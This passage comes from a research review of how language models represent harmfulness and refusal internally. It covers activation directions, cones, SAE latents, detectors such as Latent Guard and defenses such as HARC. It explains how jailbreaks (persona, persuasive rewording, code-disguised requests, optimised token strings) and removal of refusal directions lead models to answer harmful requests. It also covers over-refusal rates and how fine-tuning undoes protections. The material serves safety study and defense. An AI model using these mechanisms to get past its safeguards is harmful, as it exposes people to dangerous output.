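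A more decisive test would ask whether the request is safe, so that "No" means harmful. The harmfulness direction should then produce "No", while a preference for agreement would still produce "Certainly". Another control is a random direction of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction may disturb an answer. Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a rerun on Llama with vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone.

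### How much refusal depends on the harm direction

Two signals can be distinct even if one influences the other. To measure this influence, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from one request into the model's processing of the other. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far this moved the projection onto the refusal direction, then repeated the test, copying only the component along the harm direction.

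In OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the harm component reproduced 33% of the full effect across 42 pairs. The figure was 38% in Qwen2.5 7B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. The harm direction therefore accounts for a substantial part, but not all, of the change in the refusal signal between such requests. In Llama, a wider set of directions for moral content reproduced 85% of the effect.

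These percentages describe an internal projection, and a shift in it does not always change the reply. This matters most for OLMo-3, which refused only about 17% of requests at the highest level of harmful intent in a separate test. The comparison between models is also rough, because Reblitz-Richardson had only 19 pairs for Qwen and chose an earlier layer for Llama, before the point where its reply appears to be determined.

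### A detector based on the harmfulness score

Harmfulness scores could be used to catch a model's mistakes if they stay accurate when it wrongly refuses or complies. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard labels a request harmful if its layer-averaged score is above zero. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the centres.

The table compares its accuracy with Llama Guard 3's. Every prompt had already led the named chat model to give the wrong kind of reply. The first three rows cover harmful requests that succeeded through jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse.

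| Type of prompt (Latent Guard / Llama Guard 3) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of tokens added | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

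Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. It had some advantage because its examples could include other prompts from XSTest and SORRY-Bench, the sources of the last two rows.

Latent Guard did much worse on less familiar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, Llama Guard 3 correctly labelled 92.6% of the safe prompts and 47.2% of the unsafe ones. The corresponding figures for Latent Guard were 80.1% and 34.0% with Qwen2, and 83.5% and 31.7% with Llama 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe ones.

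The other test used an OpenAI moderation dataset with eight categories of unsafe text. Latent Guard detected 20–53% of each category with Qwen2 or Llama 3, while Llama Guard 3 detected 50–94%. Adding about 50 examples from the dataset to the harmful centre raised Latent Guard's range to 83–96%. These figures cover only unsafe text, so the improvement may partly come from flagging more text in that style, whether or not it is safe. A threshold fixed at zero is also vulnerable to the shifts between datasets that Tsatsos found, and changing the examples moves the boundary as well as the direction.

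Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed, much as harmful and harmless prompts remain separable after refusal ablation. Latent Guard would still have flagged these requests. The result applies to narrow fine-tuning on a few hundred examples at most, and longer training might well change the score.

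After fine-tuning, the researchers computed the difference in activations at the last template token between harmless requests and the harmful requests that the model now accepted. Adding this direction to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, which fell slightly as the fine-tuning set grew. If the activations at this token represented only whether the model will refuse, two groups of requests that it accepts should not differ along a refusal direction. Perhaps some information about harm remains there, and fine-tuning weakens its influence on the reply.

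### Harm and refusal while the model writes its reply

Chua, Wu and colleagues extended the analysis from the prompt to the reply. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They extracted the two prompt directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. For the reply, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and computed

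harmfulness in the reply = mean of harmful replies − mean of benign replies

refusal in the reply = mean of refusals − mean of harmful replies

The models normally refused harmful prompts, so the harmful replies came from runs with the refusal direction ablated. This gives separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt and for the reply, four in total.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the prompt directions for harm and refusal peaks around layer 12 and is lowest in layers 20 to 28. A researcher who compared them only in the middle layers might conclude that harm and refusal are one signal. Qwen2.5 7B has no comparable peak there, and its cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers.

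The angle between the two reply directions is harder to interpret because the mean of the harmful replies enters their formulas with opposite signs. If the three means varied independently and by the same amount, the cosine would be about −0.5, so zero is not a neutral baseline. In Llama, the cosine was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. Positive values mean that refusals lie even further from benign replies than harmful replies do, along the direction from benign to harmful. This might be because refusals often mention the danger explicitly.

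Chua and colleagues used the four directions to compare jailbreaks in Llama. Successful prompts that gave the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Requests disguised as computer code activated neither. Prompts rewritten by an automated method suppressed the harmfulness direction and activated the refusal direction, but the model still answered them. This last result does not fit the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and it suggests that a high projection at one layer is not enough to predict a refusal. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar split. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero, while other jailbreaks mainly lowered the refusal score.

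Once the model began to reply, both the persona prompts and the rewritten ones produced activations close to those of ordinary harmful replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it. The activations do contain that information, but they also reflect the harmful words the model has just written. A signal at this stage could help a monitor stop a reply, but it does not show whether the model had recognised the request as harmful before replying.

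### Do the four directions replicate?

Chua and colleagues report the same structure in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they chose the layer with the highest value of

(1 − |cos(hₚ, rₚ)|) · (1 − |cos(hᵣ, rᵣ)|) · |cos(hₚ, hᵣ)| · |cos(rₚ, rᵣ)|

where h is a harmfulness direction, r is a refusal direction, and the subscripts p and r stand for prompt and reply. The score is high when harmfulness and refusal point in different directions at each position, but each concept keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to reply. The comparison across families then looks for these same properties at the selected layer, so the search itself favours finding them, as it does with probes.

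Even with this advantage, how clearly harmfulness and refusal separated in the prompt varied between models. The paper reports that this separation was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen. It also reports that the two concepts separated in the reply in all five models, and that each concept stayed positively aligned between prompt and reply. However, its account of Qwen is inconsistent, because its detailed analysis gives low cosines between the prompt directions and a cosine of 0.69 between the reply directions at layer 27, which indicates clearer separation in the prompt than in the reply. The evidence better supports the claim that these models have distinguishable harmfulness and refusal directions than the claim that all five share one four-part structure.

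### Training the two signals to move together

If jailbreaks work by activating one signal without the other, training could try to make them rise together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, does this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. For a harmful prompt, part of the training loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction, and m is 0.5. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive cosine with either direction. The same terms apply to the reply. Two other terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers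 to harmless ones close to the original model's.

Training raises both the harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful examples and lowers both on harmless ones, in the hope that they will also move together on new prompts. Neither part of the formula makes one signal depend on the other, but the cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers and the layers after them.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four jailbreaks and had GPT-4o rate how harmful each reply was. Ratings in the table are rescaled to run from 0 (safest) to 1 (most harmful). CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures over-refusal here. Capability is the average score on five general benchmarks.

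| Measure (before → after HARC) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four jailbreaks | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
| Requests disguised as code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| Refusals on XSTest | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 3.5% |
| Refusals on CoCoNot | 7.4% → 8.1% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 2.7% → 14.8% |
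| Capability | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 | 0.793 → 0.795 | 0.798 → 0.785 |

HARC made the smaller models much harder to jailbreak, with little change in capability, and mostly reduced over-refusal. A competing method, RepBend, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's jailbreak average to 0.019, but only by making it refuse every safe XSTest prompt. HARC increased over-refusal on both benchmarks in the two larger models, and Qwen2.5 72B's rate on CoCoNot rose more than fivefold.

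Only part of the improvement comes from coupling. Chua and colleagues also trained models with only the refusal examples and the term that preserves harmless answers. Averaged over three of the jailbreaks, this lowered the harmfulness rating from 0.492 to 0.233 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the full method lowered it to 0.120. Training without coupling thus accounts for about 70% of the drop in Llama and about half of it in Qwen2.5 7B. Coupling accounts for the rest and also reduces over-refusal.

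Using both positions added little protection beyond using one. Coupling only in the prompt gave the same average rating as the full method in Llama (0.120) and a slightly better one in Qwen (0.147 versus 0.173). The full method had the lowest over-refusal, although in Llama it differed from the prompt-only version by only about one XSTest prompt.

Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop. In both smaller models, they stayed close to harmless prompts along the harmfulness and refusal directions even after training. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, which these requests barely produce.

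The protection is also easy to undo for anyone who can change the model's weights. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples, it returned to its original behaviour about as quickly as a model with ordinary refusal training. The protection from Circuit Breakers, a method that redirects the activations of harmful requests more broadly, lasted roughly two and a half times as long. Chua and colleagues think HARC's protection is quick to remove because the method changes the model so narrowly, which they also think is why it reduces capability so little.

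## Whether refusal is one direction, several directions or a region

Even if a model represents harm and refusal separately, refusal itself may involve more than one direction. The claim that refusal is a single direction can mean that changing one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses. It can also mean that no other direction has this effect, or that the model computes refusal in one dimension, so that everything it represents about a request affects refusal only by raising or lowering a single number.

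Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in the models they tested, but other directions may control it too. The model in the earlier example refuses when the sum of two components exceeds 5, with harmful requests at (3, 3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Either component controls refusal, even though the model computes refusal in one dimension because only the sum matters.

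Conversely, a model might have one check for fraud and another for violence, both of which depend on the same earlier signal of harm. Removing that signal would disable both checks, so removing one direction would be enough to stop refusals even though the checks are separate. The number of directions that change behaviour can therefore differ from the number of dimensions the model uses to compute it.

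### Searching for directions by their effects

The difference in means gives only one candidate for each layer and token, so it is poorly suited to counting the directions that work. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one of these candidates both induced refusal when added and had acceptably small side effects when removed. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects on the model.

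The search starts from a random direction and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has three aims. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave the answers to harmless requests as they were. A loss function measures how far the direction falls short:

L = λ₁·L(add) + λ₂·L(remove) + λ₃·L(keep)

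The λs weight the aims. The search repeatedly adjusts the direction to reduce L, using the gradient, which gives how L would change if each entry of the direction changed slightly. For the third aim, the loss at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability the model normally gives a possible next token and q is its probability with the direction removed. The divergence is zero when removing the direction leaves these probabilities unchanged.

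Wollschläger and colleagues ran the search on seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. An automatic judge scored the models' replies to JailbreakBench. The average harmful-answer rate was 71.9% after removing the new direction, almost the same as the 72.1% after removing the difference in means. Without intervention, no model exceeded 9.1%. Removing the new direction also changed scores on most general benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, less than removing the difference in means did.

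The search has to optimise for two effects, refusal when the direction is added and compliance when it is removed. When the researchers optimised a direction in Llama 3 8B only for the first, removing it produced harmful answers about 20% of the time, against more than 80% when they balanced the two. A direction can therefore trigger refusal effectively even if the model doesn't depend on it to refuse.

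### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions. A concept cone in N dimensions is the set

R = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

without the zero vector. The vectors b₁ to b_N have length one and are perpendicular to each other. In two dimensions, they are like two arrows from the same point, one pointing right and one pointing up, and the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is inside it and (0.6, −0.8) is not. To count as a refusal cone, every direction in the region has to pass the tests for a refusal direction. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting one of the arrows could cancel the effect of the others.

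The search for a cone adjusts all the arrows together. It applies the three aims to directions sampled between the arrows and also to the arrows themselves, because the edges of the region tend to fail first. The researchers tested each finished cone by sampling 256 directions evenly from it and removing them one at a time.

Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in every model. But the sampled directions were not equally effective, and the weakest became much weaker as the number of dimensions rose. This happened faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones. They suggest that a larger residual stream has room for more distinct refusal directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions deteriorated so much at five dimensions that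 they suggest in an appendix that the model does not support a cone of that size. Causing refusals was easier than stopping them. In the Qwen2.5 models, nearly all the sampled directions caused refusals, even in the larger cones.

A cone shows that more than one direction works, but the model may still compute refusal in one dimension. In the model that adds two components, the sum at (3, 3) is 6, and removing any direction in the quarter-plane lowers it to 3 or less. Adding 6 units of any of these directions to (0, 0) raises the sum to at least 6. The whole quarter-plane is therefore a refusal cone, even though the decision depends only on the sum.

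The same arithmetic can reproduce the decline in the weakest directions. Suppose refusal depends on the projection onto the central direction of an N-dimensional cone, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones only along that direction. Removing the central direction erases the whole difference, but removing one of the directions at the edge erases only 1/N of it, which is 50% in two dimensions and 20% in five. Removing a direction drawn at random from the cone would erase 82% on average in two dimensions and 71% in five. Real models are less tidy, but a one-dimensional decision could produce a cone whose typical directions work well while those at its edges fail.

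Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for signs that different directions in a cone have different effects. They took several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B, removed each from the model separately, and kept the most harmful reply to each prompt. With few attempts, this gave more harmful answers than sampling the same number of replies with one fixed direction removed. With many attempts, chance variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction. For some prompts, removing one direction evidently works better than removing another. The directions may act through separate mechanisms, or the prompts may just start at different points relative to the same threshold.

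### Representational independence

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation does not change the projection onto the other at that layer, but it can change the projection at later layers. Suppose the two directions are the first and second entries of an activation, and the next layer adds the first entry to the second. The activation (3, 1) then becomes (3, 4). If an experimenter removes the first direction before that layer, the activation is (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the projection onto the second direction is 1 instead of 4.

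Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They identified a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Two perpendicular refusal directions might therefore be two ways of changing the same later signal.

They propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

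cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

Here x is the normal activation, x₋ᵥ is the activation when v is removed throughout the model, and x₋ᵣ is the activation when r is removed. The condition accounts for all the effects of earlier layers on an intervention. In practice, the search penalises squared differences between the two sides, so it finds directions that are approximately independent.

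The researchers repeated the search five times, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference in means and all directions already found. Removing any one of these directions had a clearly larger effect than removing a random one, but directions found later had smaller effects. Either the models contain few such directions or the added constraints made the search harder. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of the directions together steadily increased harmful answers, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

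Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results support several separate inputs to refusal, but those inputs could still feed one decision. In the model that adds two components, removing one leaves the other unchanged. A request at (6, 6) is still refused after one component is removed, because the sum is 6, but not after both are removed. Removing more independent directions would therefore have a growing effect in that model too. The search also did not enforce independence in the last tenth of the layers, where separate signals must somehow combine to select the first word of the reply.

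### How many directions an intervention needs

The finding that many directions work does not show whether using several at once achieves more than using one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Adding directions up to that number should improve control, or at least not worsen it, and control should then level off. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They counted an intervention as successful only if it changed the behaviour and left the reply coherent.

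One direction was enough to control ordinary safety refusals. It induced refusal almost as well as a larger set of directions did, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. Being able to control refusal with one direction does not conflict with the existence of cones of refusal directions.

Wang and colleagues also report that different methods gave distinct directions with similar effects, but the methods are closely related. K-means with a single cluster gives the difference in means, and singular value decomposition (SVD) will usually find a leading direction close to the difference in means when the average difference is large. Principal component analysis is more informative because it first subtracts the average difference. It worked in Qwen but not in Llama, where that subtraction may have removed the direction that mattered.

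The study then tested refusals that the prompt itself demands by telling the models to refuse every request, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. The direction for safety refusals did little to stop these refusals, so the study built new sets of directions by comparing refusing and compliant replies to harmless questions. Even with five of these directions, Llama went on refusing and Qwen became incoherent.

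Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. But in Llama, the same five directions also failed to stop refusals of plain harmful requests, which a single direction from the other comparison had stopped. The problem may therefore be the choice of directions rather than their number. The new directions came from the last token of a finished reply, but the cause of a refusal must act before the model writes it. These directions may therefore describe what a completed refusal looks like more than what causes it.

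### What safety training changes

Another approach is to count the directions that safety training changes. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. They trained one version with supervised training on target outputs and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The average harmfulness of replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

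At each layer, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the new activation from the old one, x′ ≈ Wx + b. The part of the change that depends on the prompt is (W − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. SVD splits it into a sum:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term measures the old activation along a direction v and shifts it along a direction u, with the singular value σ setting the size of the shift. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest, and the first v is the dominant direction.

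If a few terms account for nearly all of the change, it is low-rank. Pan and colleagues define effective rank as the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen share of the total. With singular values of 9, 3 and 1, the squares are 81, 9 and 1. The first accounts for 89% of the total and the first two for 99%, so the effective rank is 1 at τ = 0.85 and 2 at τ = 0.95.

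In the supervised version, the effective rank was 1 in each of the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the end. In the DPO version, it kept rising to the last layer. The effective rank covers only what this training changed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already refuse plainly harmful requests, and Pan and colleagues note that features the model had before training may not appear in the shift.

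In later layers, the dominant direction was about as accurate as a probe at predicting whether the trained model would refuse. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's refusals. To interpret the smaller directions, the researchers traced each one to the words that activated it by dividing a projection into contributions from the input tokens. The table shows four directions at layer 14, which the paper illustrates with one handcrafted prompt. The last column gives each direction's contribution to the dominant direction at layer 25, where a negative value means that the direction works against refusal.

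| Direction at layer 14, by size | What activates it | Contribution at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | Harmful subject matter | 0.517 |
| 2 | Words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene | −0.108 |
| 5 | Mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play jailbreaks | 0.094 |
| 6 | An imaginary scene combined with a demand for an eager reply | 0.086 |

An intervention supports this interpretation of the sixth direction. Removing the direction made the trained model stop refusing jailbreaks from PAIR, an automated method that often uses this combination, while it still refused other kinds. This is better evidence of a distinct function than a general fall in refusals would be, because if the removal had only weakened the final decision to refuse, it should have affected other jailbreaks too.

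Pan and colleagues next suppressed most of the smaller directions together, leaving the dominant ones and any that correlated strongly with harmfulness. Refusals fell, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the smaller directions help cause refusal. But the suppression also moved the projection onto the dominant direction away from its usual value for harmful prompts and further from its value for harmless ones. If the suppression had only removed evidence of danger, one would expect the projection to move towards the harmless value. The intervention may have pushed the activations outside the range that the later layers normally handle.

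The supervised result also depends on the training targets. The main text describes them as refusals, but according to the appendix they were labels classifying each prompt as safe or unsafe. Training a model to choose between two labels could easily concentrate the change along one direction, particularly in the last layer. DPO trained the model on full replies, and its effective rank was higher at the end. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's more diverse outputs.

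Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a related explanation for why refusal so often looks one-dimensional. Refusals in training data tend to start with the same few words. When a model learns to begin a reply with a token r, the gradient of the loss at the final-layer activation is

g = −w_r + Σₖ pₖwₖ

where wₖ is the vector that the model uses to score token k as the next word, and pₖ is that token's current probability. Training moves the activation against the gradient and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, all the harmful prompts get a push in that same direction, whatever their subject.

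Labunets measures the spread of these pushes with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 9, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 91/81, or about 1.12. For the matrix that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If 80% start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25. If four tokens each start a quarter of the refusals, it is 4.

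In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the changes caused by training on first tokens partly matched the model's refusal direction. When openings were more varied, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction had less effect. The experiments cover one small model and partly rely on synthetic fine-tuning data, so they do not establish that repeated openings explain the result in larger models. They suggest that the number of directions can depend on how developers phrase refusals in the training data, as well as on how the model represents harm.

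### Directions that work but may not be in use

Gradient search selects directions for their effect on behaviour, so it could find one that the model never uses to refuse. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. The second entry is always 0 in normal operation, but pushing it below −1 would make the model comply, and pushing it above 1 would make it refuse. Gradient search could find the second entry, even though the model normally decides whether to refuse using entries other than these two.

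The direction (0.71, 0.71) meets all three aims of the search. Removing it from a harmful request at (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), so the model complies. Removing it from harmless requests at (0, 0) does not change them. Adding 4 units of it to a harmless request gives about (2.8, 2.8), so the model refuses. The direction also separates the two groups, with projections of 2.8 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Yet the model's normal refusals do not use the second entry, and the first has no influence on them.

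Wollschläger and colleagues provide some evidence against such a complete artefact. Their directions also worked on sets of harmful requests that the search had not used. They then tested whether text alone could weaken the first of the independent directions, using strings of tokens optimised to do so. The strings did weaken it, and the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when the direction was removed. But because the strings were optimised, the result does not show that the direction varies in this way when the model reads ordinary requests. In the invented example, a strange enough prompt might also push the second entry below −1.

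A better check would split the direction into the part along which activations vary across ordinary requests and the part along which they do not. In the example, removing only the first entry has no effect on refusal, which shows that the earlier result was an artefact. A second check would compare the altered activations with those that real harmless requests produce. An activation of (2, −2) resembles neither group, since the second entry is otherwise always zero. If the model normally uses a direction, setting the activation's value along it to that of a closely matched harmless request should be enough to change the reply, without producing an unusual activation.

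### Several routes to the same decision

Directions that the model does use may still be redundant, meaning that they all affect the same later computation. The most direct evidence comes from *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), which obtained refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways: by taking the difference in means, by training a vector to produce example replies, and by training one to favour one kind of reply over its opposite. All three vectors act at the same layer, but their cosine similarities are only 0.10 to 0.42.

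The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each vector's effect, meaning the set of connections between attention components, MLPs and the output that carried it. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, measured as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that were also in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

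Very different directions can therefore act through much the same parts of a model, so counting directions is a risky way to count mechanisms. However, the connections link whole components, and two signals could pass through the same MLP while remaining distinct inside it. The overlap shows that redundancy is common among refusal vectors at one layer. Cheng and colleagues did not test the cones or the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether representationally independent directions can also be redundant.

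Directions that work through different mechanisms should affect behaviour differently. For example, Pan and colleagues found that removing a small direction affected only PAIR prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that directions for two kinds of refusal both generally made models refuse more, but led them to give different reasons. If the directions in a cone were redundant, any that changed the later decision by the same amount should make the model refuse the same prompts for the same reasons.

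Experiments can also test whether the model computes refusal in one dimension. To study attention, Cheng and colleagues applied a refusal vector while holding the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values they have without the vector. This reduced the vector's effect by only 8.8% on average, whereas holding fixed the content that attention passes along reduced it by 64%. To test for a single dimension, an experimenter could similarly hold the projection onto one late direction at its normal value while adding or removing each direction in a cone at an earlier layer. If refusal no longer responded to any of them, they would all be acting through that one dimension. If some still changed refusal, the decision would need at least one more dimension.

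## Sparse features and the different kinds of refusal

A refusal direction may combine several signals, such as the subject of a request, the danger it poses and the wording of the upcoming refusal. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split an activation into features, so researchers can check which features different kinds of refusal share. Refusals of harmful requests and refusals given for other reasons seem to depend on partly different signals, but it is less clear whether those signals contribute to a single decision.

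### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder turns the activation x into a list of numbers f, one for each direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds the weighted directions up again:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are called latents, or features in many papers. Each latent has its own decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, using a σ that keeps a latent's value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. Most values end up at zero, which makes f a sparse code. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*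 (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 latents for activations with 3,584 entries. On average, about 91 of those latents are active at a time.

Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction and the second a short code. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3.5, 4) is exactly 5 times the third direction plus 0.5 times the first. Using only the third direction, with a coefficient of 5.3, gives (3.18, 4.24), with a squared error of 0.16. Adding the latent for (1, 0) therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.16. A higher λ gives a code that is easier to read but drops the small component along (1, 0).

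An SAE can look accurate while leaving out a small component of the activation that later layers use. When He and colleagues allowed 160 active latents instead of 80, the share of activation variance that their reconstructions captured barely changed, but the model generally predicted text better with the reconstructions in place of the original activations. They also trained their SAEs on educational web pages, where refusals by an assistant are presumably rare.

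### Finding latents for refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* selects refusal latents by firing rate, which is the share of prompts on which a latent is above zero at the token just before the reply. The score for latent j is

Δⱼ = fⱼ(harmful and refused) − fⱼ(harmless and answered)

A latent that fires on 28 of 32 refused harmful prompts and 4 of 32 answered harmless ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75.

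As with a probe, a high score does not show that a latent causes refusal. A latent that only detects talk of weapons could score as well as one that triggers refusals. The score also ignores how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that is active on every prompt but ten times stronger on harmful ones scores zero.

Labels for latents are also inconclusive. The researchers had GPT-4 label latents from the prompts that activated them most. It described latent 7137 as responding to requests with missing material when given prompts from all the datasets, but as responding to requests for malware and doxxing when given only prompts about crime. The researchers conclude that such latents have several meanings, but the label may instead mostly reflect which prompts GPT-4 was shown.

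A better comparison also includes harmful prompts that the model answers. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, compare each latent's average activation in refusals with its averages in neutral answers and in harmful answers:

score = refusals − max(neutral answers, harmful answers)

If a latent averages 5 in refusals, 1 in neutral answers and 4.8 in harmful answers, it scores only 0.2, because it mostly tracks harmful subject matter. If its average in harmful answers is 0.5 instead, it scores 4. But these averages come from the text of the replies, so the method may favour latents that represent the words of an apology over those that lead the model to refuse.

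Researchers still have to intervene on a latent to learn its effect, which may vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents in Gemma 2 2B and measured how the scores of possible next words changed. They compared each result with the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the original activation, so that reconstruction error would not be mistaken for an effect of the removal. Few latents changed the output in the same direction across contexts. Latents tied to stable facts, such as a city's country, had more consistent effects than latents that helped copy or look up something in the prompt. The study did not cover refusal, but it shows that a latent can have a clear meaning and a causal effect and still be unreliable for steering the model.

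### Steering refusal and its side effects

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether amplifying latents could make a model refuse more. It identified latents that could steer refusal in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites it as evidence that such steering can improve safety while making a model worse at unrelated tasks. A latent's decoder direction may affect much more than the behavior its label describes.

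He and colleagues used the same approach to find refusal latents in Qwen3. They paired a harmful request with a refusal and looked for latents that were active often and strongly while the model processed the refusal. They then added the decoder direction of one such latent during generation. The table shows refusal rates in Qwen3 4B.

| Prompts | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, steered | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, steered |
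|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3.2% | 51.6% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| WildGuard | 4.4% | 30.7% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| Prompts from Arditi and colleagues | 0.8% | 28.5% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

The latent clearly promotes refusal, but it does not distinguish harmful from harmless requests very well. On all three sets, the refusal rate rose more for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. On XSTest, this is partly because the model already refused most harmful prompts. That does not explain the WildGuard result, where the model still answered almost half of the harmful prompts after steering.

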